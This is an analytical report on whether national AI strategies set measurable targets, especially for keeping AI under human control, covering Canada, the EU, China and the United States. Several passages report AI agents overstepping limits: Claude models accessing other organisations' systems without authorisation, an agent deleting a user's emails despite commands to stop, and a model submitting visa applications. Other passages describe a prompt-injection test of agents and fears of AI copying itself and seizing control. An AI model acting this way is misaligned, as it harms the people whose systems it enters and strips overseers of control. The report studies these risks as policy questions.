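Outcomes are closer to what governments want, but they are easier to announce than to verify. In its strategy, the Government of Canada expects GDP to rise by 3 percent, or nearly $200 billion, but gives no date. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) describes the $200 billion as additional growth that will create 250,000 jobs over five years. Hemmadi and Osman (2026), reporting for the Canadian news site The Logic, describe it as a cumulative total by 2031. The cumulative reading makes more sense, because $200 billion would be 3 percent of a single year's GDP only if Canada's economy were about twice its actual size.

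It is also unclear how much of the gain the government could credit to its strategy. The government reports that forecasters expect wider use of AI to raise labour productivity by between 0.3 and 1.1 percent a year before the strategy has any effect. Over five years that adds up to between about 1.5 and 5.6 percent, which already includes a gain of 3 percent. If the 3 percent is meant to come on top of this growth, checking it will require an estimate of how productivity would have grown without the strategy.

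The job targets have a simpler flaw. The government intends to create "up to" 90,000 jobs and placements and to help create "up to" 250,000 jobs. This wording sets a maximum, so even a very small number of new jobs would meet the targets. Another chapter gives the larger figure as "over 250,000", which sets a minimum that the government could miss. On the day of the launch, Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reported that opposition Conservatives and independent experts found the strategy "very short on details".

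### Safety as an input

Canada's strategy has all three kinds of measure for adoption. The inputs include $500 million in financing to help smaller firms use AI and another $500 million for regional adoption programmes. The output is the rise from 12 to 60 percent, and the outcome is the gain in GDP.

Canada's AI strategy funds safety work but sets no measurable target for safety. The government will spend $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which is to track emerging risks, carry out technical research and evaluate models. The government did not set how many models should be tested or what level of safety they should reach. Protecting Canadians against AI risks and online harms is the first item in the list headed "Outcomes for Canada", but it has no figure, while the targets for jobs, adoption and GDP further down all do.

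Chinese policy documents have a similar imbalance. In "AI Plus", the State Council called for systems to monitor AI technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, but set no measure of how well they should work. A later plan for AI in manufacturing has the same pattern, though it covers one sector and so is not a national strategy. According to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, Chinese officials will select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and "comprehensively enhance safety and security governance capabilities", but the safety and security goal has no numerical target.

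The EU has the most developed system for checking progress, and it too leaves safety out. Under the 2022 decision, the Commission sets indicators for each target, member states supply the data, and the Commission publishes a report every year. If a country falls far behind its expected path, it or the Commission can open formal talks on what to change. The European Commission's 2026 report follows 12 main indicators over four years:

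- four for broadband, 5G and semiconductors
- four for business, covering AI use, cloud use, the digitalisation of small firms and the number of "unicorns", which are startups worth at least a billion
- two for digital skills
- two for online public services

None of them concerns AI safety. Yet the Commission reports in the same document that about four in five Europeans want AI carefully regulated for safety, even if that slows developers down.

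The EU's numerical targets also let people see when a policy is failing. The EU aims to make at least 20 percent of the world's cutting-edge semiconductors by value by 2030, but the Commission's semiconductor indicator rose only from 8.6 percent in 2021 to 8.8 percent in 2025. The EU has no equivalent figure to show whether Europeans are losing the ability to stop the AI systems they use. The Commission was due to review the targets later in 2026 and could propose changes.

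### Rankings

Governments also judge themselves by their international rankings. The State Council's 2017 plan noted that China ranked second in the world for both scientific papers and invention patents. South Korea's indicators included "AI technology competitiveness". Canada's 2026 strategy cited several rankings, mainly to show where the country was weak.

| What the ranking compares | Canada's place |
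|---|---|
| Venture capital invested in AI | 5th |
| Share of people using AI | 15th, at 37 percent |
| Public trust in AI systems | 42nd of 47 |
| AI training and literacy | 44th of 47 |

Investment is an input, and the other three measures describe a population's habits, attitudes and skills. None of the four compares countries on how safe their AI systems are or how well people can control them.

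A rank depends on other countries' results, so Canada could fall in the table even if the share of its people using AI rose from 37 to 45 percent. It also depends on how many countries are ranked, since 42nd place is close to last among 47 but would be respectable among 190. Ranking countries on controllability would have a further drawback, because the leading country might still be unable to stop its most capable systems.

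Trust is the closest of these subjects to safety. The Canadian government calls it the "north star" of the strategy and reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, but it set no target for trust, and there are good reasons to be cautious about one. The trust ranking, from an international study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, compares what people think of AI systems, which may differ from how the systems behave. A government could raise trust by making AI safer or by advertising it better, and the ranking would not distinguish between the two. Distrust would also be sensible if a country's AI agents often ignored commands to stop.

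## How often do government documents mention loss of control?

Government documents rarely mention loss of control, and most of the passages that do are voluntary. Researchers have searched for the risk under three descriptions: AI that people cannot control or shut down, AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI whose general cognitive abilities match or exceed a human's. These descriptions overlap but differ, so the counts cannot be combined into one rate.

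The search covered laws, bills and guidelines as well as some national strategies. Its counts show how governments write about the risk in general, but not what share of the roughly 95 national strategies mention it.

### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

Schwab and colleagues come closest to counting mentions of loss of control itself. They studied the European Union and 19 countries and territories, including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. None of the 20 is home to a frontier model developer. In June and July 2026 they found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and extracted 382 passages, which they call provisions. Each provision had to concern at least one of four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating AI systems, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

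Most provisions also needed a clear link to general-purpose AI. The document could define such AI, for example, or the passage could address a harm specific to it. Passages about loss of control, or about AI helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, qualified without that link, even in a document about AI in general. The researchers call these risks "brightlines" because in their view narrow AI systems do not pose them. They looked for both risks before applying the general test, which tended to exclude such passages.

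Their definition of loss of control includes systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down, systems that resist human oversight, and systems that recursively improve themselves.

This procedure makes the study unlikely to miss a passage on loss of control. It also gives the sample more of these passages than an ordinary collection of government documents would have, because a document could qualify by addressing the risk. The researchers still found few such passages. The table shows which risks the provisions on risk assessment name. Some provisions name several.

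| Risk | Provisions on risk assessment |
|---|---|
| Cross-cutting risks | 29 |
| Fundamental rights | 21 |
| Cyber risks | 21 |
| Threats to democracy or manipulation of society | 15 |
| Loss of control | 11 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 11 |
| Concentration of power | 5 |

The study's other figures imply about 60 provisions on risk assessment in total, so the 11 that mention loss of control make up roughly one in six. Five of the 11, all from the EU, call for an assessment before a model's release. Another four assign the assessment to a public authority but don't require it before release.

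Tests of controllability are rarer. Only four of the 136 provisions on evaluation involve testing whether people can stop or override a system, or prevent it from resisting shutdown. Three are in the 2026 AI assessment framework of New South Wales, an Australian state, and the fourth is in India's 2025 governance guidelines. Government agencies in New South Wales have to use the framework, which includes checks on whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. These checks are among the most concrete passages on control in the sample.

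The sample also has 127 prohibitions, and nearly three quarters of those on loss of control come from the United Arab Emirates. Governments word them very differently:

- Emirati ethics documents rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people.
- The New South Wales framework calls for limits on self-replication and for real-time kill switches.
- India's guidelines require human approval before AI takes critical actions autonomously.
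- The EU's Code of Practice commits developers who sign it not to proceed in certain circumstances.

Schwab and colleagues treat all four as versions of one risk, which is reasonable but debatable. A ban on AI that deceives people could also be classed as a rule about manipulation or ethics. If a stricter coder classed all the Emirati passages that way, most of the prohibitions on loss of control would no longer be counted.

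### Mostly voluntary

The EU has 26 of the 85 provisions in binding law and Brazil has 18, while half of the jurisdictions have none. The provisions on loss of control appear even less binding than the rest.

The EU has only one binding provision on risk assessment, so at least four of its five provisions on assessing loss of control before release must be voluntary. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks, but the detailed list of those risks, which includes loss of control, is in the voluntary Code of Practice. South Korea has five binding provisions on risk assessment, more than any other jurisdiction in the sample, but none mentions loss of control.

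None of the four provisions on controllability testing is in binding law. At most two of the Emirati prohibitions on loss of control can be binding, because Schwab and colleagues found only two binding provisions of any kind in the country, both in the data protection rules of a Dubai financial free zone. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, and they found neither of their two brightline risks in its text.

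Strategies contribute little to these counts. The researchers coded only 56 of the 382 provisions as commitments that a government made in a strategy or action plan, and those 56 cover every kind of risk, not only loss of control.

The coding was fairly careful. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus, proposed codes for about four fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. The team relied on machine translation, with further checks, for documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean.

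The study also lists 205 "confirmed absences", where a full search of a jurisdiction's documents found nothing on one of the four subjects. These show, for example, that a country has no rule on reporting serious incidents, but not that its government has never mentioned loss of control. The study also excludes defence and national security, where a government might well discuss weapons that people cannot control.

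### A thousand documents, mostly American

The largest count uses AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to classify more than 1,000 documents from a March 2026 copy of the archive. Most of these documents are American, and most of those are federal. Many are proposals that never became law. AGORA also contains some national strategies, including Ghana's, which appears in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs*.

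The initiative divides AI risks into seven domains and 24 narrower subdomains. The model gives each document a score from 1 to 3 on every subdomain:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1, none | The document does not mention the risk. |
| 2, minimal | It mentions the risk briefly, in a few sentences at most, without specific measures. |
| 3, good | It describes measures against the risk with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph. |

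The subdomain closest to loss of control is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". It ranks in neither the top five nor the bottom five subdomains by number of documents covering it across the whole archive.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for part of the archive. It covers 684 U.S. federal documents, both proposed and enacted, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows the results for some of the 24 subdomains.

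| Risk subdomain | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
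| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

About one document in 18 mentions AI with conflicting goals, and about one in 68 covers it well. Documents mention security problems nearly nine times as often, and this is the main difference between the two subjects. Federal documents that mention conflicting goals cover them about as thoroughly as security, with good coverage in 26 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for security.

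Many of these documents are narrow, so the low rate does not prove neglect. One is a section of a bill on monitoring floods, where there is no obvious reason to discuss AI with goals of its own. A national strategy is meant to cover the whole subject, so an omission there would be stronger evidence of neglect.

The subdomain is also closer to misalignment than to controllability. None of the 24 subdomains is specifically about whether people can stop a system. A bill that required a stop button on every AI agent might be scored under dangerous capabilities, lack of robustness or loss of human agency, or under none of them. Loss of human agency resembles the passive loss of control that the international experts set aside. One document can mention both conflicting goals and loss of human agency, so the number that mention at least one is between 64 and 102.

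### Can a language model score these documents?

The project began with a pilot, reported in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025). According to CSET, which took part, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents.

Six documents are too few to test how well a model recognises a rare risk. At the rate the model later found, six federal documents drawn at random would have about a 71 percent chance of containing no mention of AI with conflicting goals. In that case, agreement between the model and the reviewers would show only that both recognised the absence of the risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses spot checks to correct mistakes, but its systematic validation study is still under way.

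The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the models tended to record documents as covering a risk when the text only contained language about governance. Even a small error rate can badly distort the count for a rare risk. If the model wrongly found conflicting goals in just 2 percent of the federal documents that don't mention them, about 13 of the 38 mentions, or a third, would be false. The model could also miss real mentions, but the known bias is towards finding too many.

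Errors of this kind have affected at least one other subdomain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that its model did not identify "governance failure" reliably enough for the result to be used. Hung and colleagues apply a stricter rule, which counts a description of ordinary governance structures only if the text explains how they might fail. Governance failure still received 107 scores of "good", more than any other risk. That may be accurate, but confirming it would require a larger comparison with human coders.

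These scores are therefore more reliable as a rough ranking than as exact totals. Coding errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 332 mentions and 38, but the gap between 38 and 64 could shrink considerably if people reread the documents.

### The missing term "AGI"

*AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) uses word searches to examine official documents from the EU and 11 countries: Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It reports that none of the documents addresses AGI.

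The researchers also calculated how often ten keywords appeared, as a share of all the words in each country's documents. They chose the keywords for their prominence in academic work on AI: "risk", "trustworthiness", "privacy", "reliability", "intellectual property", "safe", "secure", "liability", "explainable" and "ethic". The list includes neither "control" nor "alignment", so the frequencies don't directly show how often the documents mention loss of control. The results omit Russia, although the paper discusses its documents elsewhere.

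High frequencies can also mislead. "Risk" makes up 0.885 percent of the words in the Australian documents and 0.742 percent of those in the British ones, but the word could refer to bias, fraud or loss of control. One of the Australian documents is called "Safe and Responsible AI in Australia", so each mention of its title would add to the count for "safe".

Reading the documents revealed relevant material that the keyword search missed. Koundouri and colleagues mention that India requires human oversight of public-sector AI and that Canada requires it for automated government decisions. Both requirements concern human control, at least over ordinary systems, but a document can describe them without using any of the ten keywords.

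The finding on AGI depends heavily on which documents the researchers chose. For Britain they used the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and an AI regulation bill then before the House of Lords. They did not use the 2021 National AI Strategy, in which the British government names the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI. Their result may be correct for those two documents, but it is wrong about British government documents as a whole.

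The choice of documents for other countries causes similar problems. The American documents are two memoranda on how federal agencies should use and buy AI. The Chinese ones are regulations on algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and weather services. Neither set includes a national AI strategy, so the study cannot show whether American or Chinese strategies discuss AGI. For India, the study included the 2018 national strategy but also a general information technology law from 2000, which was unlikely to mention AGI.

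Koundouri and colleagues write in the abstract that the documents do not address AGI, but in the conclusion they write that the term does not appear. These claims differ because a document could discuss the subject as "strong AI" or "superintelligence" without using the term. They acknowledge that AGI has no consistent working definition and that this makes it difficult to judge whether current policies address it adequately.

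Mentions of AGI are an imperfect proxy for mentions of loss of control. A government might mention AGI only as something it hopes to build, or it might set strict rules for stopping AI agents without mentioning AGI at all. An agent can ignore commands long before it matches human abilities, as one did when it deleted Summer Yue's emails.

### One sentence, three grades

Suppose a strategy contained the sentence "The ministry will test whether operators can halt AI agents that ignore commands." This is a commitment on loss of control, but it would probably get different grades under the three methods.

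| Method | Likely grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword count with the ten words of Koundouri and colleagues | Zero on every keyword | The sentence contains none of the words. |
| Human coder with the definition of Schwab and colleagues | A provision on loss of control | It directs a public body to test whether people can stop a system. |
| Language model with the scale of Hung and colleagues | 1 or 2 for conflicting goals | The sentence does not mention goals, but a model might infer them from the ignored commands. |

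The sentence "Safe, secure and ethical AI reduces risk" would score much higher on the keyword count, because it contains four of the ten keywords, but it has nothing about control. Human coders avoid that mistake, but they can disagree about borderline passages such as the Emirati ban on deception. A language model can process far more documents than a team of people and applies the same instructions to each. But if it applies a category wrongly, it may repeat the error across the whole archive.

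Even similar scales can give the same document different scores. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 governance documents on 29 kinds of risk from 0 to 3. A document earned 1 for mentioning a risk, 2 for including some provisions to reduce it, and 3 only if those provisions came with a means of enforcement. A detailed voluntary guideline could receive the top score from Hung and colleagues but only 2 from Franklin. The average across all 29 risks was 0.64, below the 1 given for a mention. Franklin's scale is better suited to distinguishing statements about a risk from action on it, though the sample is small.

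### Counts of mentions cannot reveal targets

Together, the studies are good evidence that explicit passages on loss of control exist but are uncommon, and that few are binding. Schwab and colleagues provide the strongest evidence because they searched for the risk directly and checked their codes against the original texts. The federal count supports the same conclusion, but for a related risk. Koundouri and colleagues add little on loss of control because they searched for a different term and left out some of the most relevant documents.

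The studies are much less useful for judging whether governments measure controllability, because none of their scoring systems distinguishes promises with a number from promises without one. The MIT scale could even score a promise without a number higher than one with a number. A model might score a precise, one-sentence target for the share of agents that halt on command as 2 because it is so short, while several paragraphs of procedure with no figure could score 3.

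Schwab and colleagues come closest to checking for numerical standards. They report that most provisions on evaluation name a type of test without saying what result counts as a pass, and that none of the 127 prohibitions sets an AI capability threshold at which it takes effect. These findings suggest that measurable standards are scarce, but even a pass mark for an individual system would not be a national indicator. For example, an agency can use the New South Wales framework to check whether one system shuts down without resistance, but the state would have an indicator only if it tracked a figure such as the share of all its agencies' systems that pass.

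## What do the American and Chinese strategies say about keeping AI under control?

Neither the American nor the Chinese national strategy quantifies control of AI systems. The American strategy recommends research on control, mainly so that the armed forces can rely on AI. The Chinese strategies say that AI should stay "controllable" without explaining how to check this, and China's clearest warnings about loss of control are in a separate safety framework. Since September 2026, the United States has also had a voluntary agreement with six AI companies. The agreement now has deadlines for hiring auditors and adopting standards, but its published wording does not require the standards to measure whether people can stop a model.

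### Dominance and control in the AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), opens with a statement in which President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Many of its proposals would remove regulations, speed up data centre construction or promote American technology abroad.

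A short subsection on innovation in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as archived by AGORA, covers interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a particular output, and robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly under unusual conditions or deliberate attack. According to the plan, technologists often cannot explain a model's output, so they struggle to predict its behaviour. This makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and in other work where lives are at stake.

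This is a real problem of control, but it isn't the one that most specialists mean by loss of control. The worry is that commanders won't trust AI enough to use it, and the subsection has no description of systems that resist correction or escape their operators. It recommends three actions:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, should lead a programme on interpretability, "AI control systems" and robustness against attack. Its partners would be the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body.
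- The next national plan for AI research should give priority to the same three subjects.
- Several departments should organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities.

Two of these phrases are ambiguous, and the plan doesn't define either. AI safety researchers use "AI control" for methods of preventing harm from a model that may be misaligned, but "control systems" is also the ordinary engineering term for devices such as autopilots. "Use control" is an established term in nuclear weapons work for stopping unauthorised people from using a weapon while keeping it available to authorised ones. In that sense, use control would determine who can operate an AI system, not whether the system obeys them.

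The subsection counts as a commitment because it names an action and the bodies responsible for it. The commitment is weak because the White House presents the actions as recommendations and gives them no budget, date or measure of success. When the plan came out, CSET noted that its key proposals were only proposals.

The administration was willing to measure other things. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to lead work on how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. It wanted the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how widely American, competing and hostile security services use AI. It also assigned statistical agencies to study the effect on jobs. Under the neighbouring subsection on evaluations, CAISI is to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. The subsection on control contains no such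 number. Officials who can compare AI use across rival security services could presumably also ask how often American operators fail to stop a system.

The plan also shows why word searches can mislead. CAISI is to evaluate Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". This use of "alignment" has little to do with whether a model pursues what its developers or users intend.

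### What the government did next

On the day of the launch, Trump signed three executive orders to carry out parts of the plan. According to CSET, they dealt with permits for data centres, exports of American AI and ideological bias in the models that federal agencies buy. None set up the research programme on control, and it is unclear whether that programme ever received its own budget. DARPA can also study robustness under other programmes, so related research there would not prove that the government had acted on the recommendation.

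The Department of Commerce created CAISI in June 2025 by renaming the US AI Safety Institute and changing its mission. Under the Action Plan, CAISI leads evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or change a system's behaviour.

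In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. One of its tests came close to measuring controllability. The testers gave AI agents ordinary tasks but planted malicious instructions in the material the agents would read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on the American models in the test.

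CAISI's test of whether agents follow planted instructions measures part of controllability, because an agent that follows a stranger's instructions has stopped obeying its user. Anyone with access to the models could repeat the test, and the government could track the results from year to year. But CAISI used it to compare Chinese products with American ones, and the government set no target for American agents. The test also doesn't measure whether an agent that resists every planted instruction would stop when its own user told it to.

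The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (June 2026) reports that the Pentagon agreed in May with eight leading AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks. Less than a year earlier, the White House had written that unpredictability made AI challenging to use in defence. The systems may have become more predictable since then, or the Pentagon may have accepted the risk. The Action Plan had no measure of progress on control, so outsiders have no official figure to help them tell which.

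### Legislative recommendations and early access

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law. These are not a strategy, and AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) classifies them as proposed but not enacted. Their main subjects are children, communities, creators' rights, free speech, innovation, the workforce and limits on state AI laws. Loss of control is not one of them. Depending on how Congress worded them, the limits on state laws might override measures relevant to control, such as California's SB 53, which requires developers to report incidents.

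An executive order in June dealt with frontier models more directly. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), companies could voluntarily give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems. The agencies gained no power to approve or block a release. Because the order focused on cyber capability, reviewers would mainly learn what a model could do for an attacker, and not necessarily whether the model's own operators could stop it.

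In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, partly so that Congress could use it to write legislation. Without the framework, people outside government could not tell whether the reviews included any test of control.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By then, several companies had disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

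The title misleads readers who take "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, note that it is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers who count mentions of superintelligence will therefore find the term in routine federal documents unrelated to superhuman systems.

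The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
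2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The first layer addresses loss of control more directly than the Action Plan does, because it covers actions models may take without being asked. But the Accord is a company pledge, and the president's signature does not make it a national strategy or a law. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

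The people involved disagreed about how much the text had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is consistent with either view, since it says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense but commits nobody to writing them.

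### The task force and its deadlines

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the government's work on AI, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs, but attached no penalty to the warning. A White House account of their first official meeting, on 15 October, mentions no discussion of new laws or rules.

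At that meeting the task force adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes two projects that could eventually lead to a measure of control. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

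The warning system could give the government a yearly count of cases in which models acted outside their operators' control. The count would be an indicator if the government published and tracked it. It would be hard to interpret alone, because it could rise when models became less controllable, when companies got better at noticing incidents, or when people used more agents. A rate, such as incidents per million hours of agent use, would adjust for increased use but not for better detection.

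On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates for the Accord's commitments. SpaceX, which owns xAI, took part in the talks. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the five commitments.

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
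| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The last commitment is weaker than the others because a company that tried and failed to convene its board committee would still have met it.

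### Procedures or controllability?

The published wording suggests that the January standards will cover procedures. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies will have "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Such standards apply to a company's own safeguards, and the wording does not require all six companies to use the same ones. The White House has not announced a maximum failure rate or how quickly a person must be able to halt a model.

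The December commitments are even easier to meet without measuring anything. A company could meet all three deadlines by appointing a team, signing a contract with an auditor and publishing a timetable, all before the auditor tests any models.

The Accord requires more than paperwork in one respect, because an outside auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". A serious auditor would test them, for example by having a model make 1,000 attempts to reach a forbidden server and counting how many the company's monitoring caught. That would measure how well the monitoring works. But each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so one that designed its monitoring to catch 90 percent of attempts could pass with a result that another company would treat as a failure. The public might never see the target or the result, because none of the announced commitments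 requires the companies to publish their audits.

Monitoring is also only part of controllability. A company could detect within seconds that an agent had entered someone else's system and still need hours to shut it down, especially if the agent had started copies of itself elsewhere. The Accord comes closest to addressing this problem when it promises to fix any issues that the teams identify, but none of the four layers mentions shutting down or overriding a model.

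On this evidence, the companies could satisfy the standards by showing that they have procedures. They could decide, or the task force could ask them, to go further when they write the standards, for instance by including a test of how quickly staff can stop a running agent. As of early December, neither the companies nor the task force had announced such a test.

### Four Chinese phrases

Chinese official texts contain several phrases that English translations render with the word "control", and they refer to different things.

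| Chinese phrase | Usual translation | What it usually describes |
|---|---|---|
| *zizhu kekong* | Self-reliant and controllable | Chips, software and supply chains that foreigners cannot cut off |
| *anquan kekong* | Secure and controllable | Often suppliers and equipment, but sometimes AI itself |
| *anquan, kekao, kekong* | Safe, reliable and controllable | The development and use of AI |
| *shikong* | Loss of control | Something that people can no longer control |

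*Anquan* adds to the difficulty because it means both safety and security. Translators have to choose one English word or use both.

Xi Jinping used two of the phrases in a speech to the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025. He wanted China to build self-reliant and controllable AI hardware and software, which concerns supply. He also wanted laws, risk warnings and emergency systems to ensure that AI was safe, reliable and controllable, which concerns the technology and its effects. The second phrase is still broader than controllability in the sense used here, because it covers the state's ability to regulate companies and what their systems produce, as well as an operator's ability to stop a machine.

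### China's strategies

In its 2017 development plan, China's State Council wanted to minimise AI's risks and ensure that AI development was safe, reliable and controllable. In context, "controllable" refers to the technology rather than to foreign suppliers. The risks the Council went on to discuss included job disruption, privacy breaches, and challenges to law, social ethics and international relations, but not systems that resist human correction.

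The plan sets a goal of having "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025. The Chinese word translated as "control" is *guankong*, which normally refers to management and regulation by an authority, so the State Council was more likely describing officials' power over AI and its uses than an operator's power over a machine. If the goal concerned loss of control, it would count as a commitment because it has a date. As it stands, the plan counts as a mention at most, because it expresses a general wish to keep AI controllable.

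The "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 are more specific about present-day problems. The State Council listed the opacity of models, their tendency to make up facts and algorithmic discrimination as risks to guard against. It used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" in a passage on global governance, where it again refers to AI itself. The opinions do not describe AI that escapes human control. The monitoring and emergency response systems they call for might help with such an AI agent, but officials could also design them only for fraud, misinformation or data leaks. "AI Plus" therefore also counts as a mention at most, even though it sets precise targets for the adoption of AI agents.

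China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 covers the whole economy, so it isn't a national AI strategy. The Party's Central Committee set the plan's direction in its October 2025 proposals, which called for wider use of AI, better laws and ethical rules to govern it, and stronger national security capabilities in AI and other emerging fields. The proposals use "controllable" only to describe industrial supply chains. Their call for better AI governance doesn't mention loss of control, so they don't reach any of the four levels.

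### China's safety framework

The clearest Chinese statements about loss of control are in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national committee on cybersecurity standards first issued in September 2024. The framework warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, "attempting to seize control from humans". It also treated control over the supply of chips and software as a safety problem, warning that other countries might disrupt it.

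Version 2.0, from September 2025, gave the subject more weight. It made guarding against loss of control one of the framework's governing principles and stated that humans should keep ultimate control of AI. It also proposed grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

The framework qualifies as a commitment because it sets out measures for developers, service providers and users, but it is guidance that companies are not legally bound to follow. The risk grades do not measure controllability. A medical system used in every Chinese hospital would probably receive a high grade because of its setting and scale, whether or not doctors could stop it.

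### Comparing like with like

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is the American document that most resembles China's framework. Like China's, it is voluntary guidance for organisations that develop or use AI. In the Action Plan, the White House recommended revising the NIST framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The NIST framework does not describe anything as extreme as AI seizing control, but it is more practical about stopping systems. It says organisations should have mechanisms to override or deactivate AI that behaves in ways its designers didn't intend. They should also use safety metrics that reflect, among other things, "response times for AI system failures". This is close to an indicator of controllability, because an organisation could measure and track its response times. But it remains a commitment, because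 each organisation chooses its own metrics and the framework sets no target and does not require the government to collect the results.

| Kind of document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | AI Action Plan (2025): commitment | 2017 plan and "AI Plus" (2025): mention at most |
| Proposals for wider plans or laws | Legislative recommendations (2026): none among the main subjects | Party proposals for the five-year plan (2025): none |
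| Safety framework | NIST framework (2023): commitment | Safety framework 2.0 (2025): commitment |

The choice of documents can reverse the comparison. Comparing the Action Plan with China's safety framework suggests that only China takes loss of control seriously, because only the Chinese text describes machines competing with people for control. Comparing the Accord with "AI Plus" suggests that only the United States does, because only the American text would have auditors check for rogue behaviour. Both comparisons match a strategy with a different kind of document.

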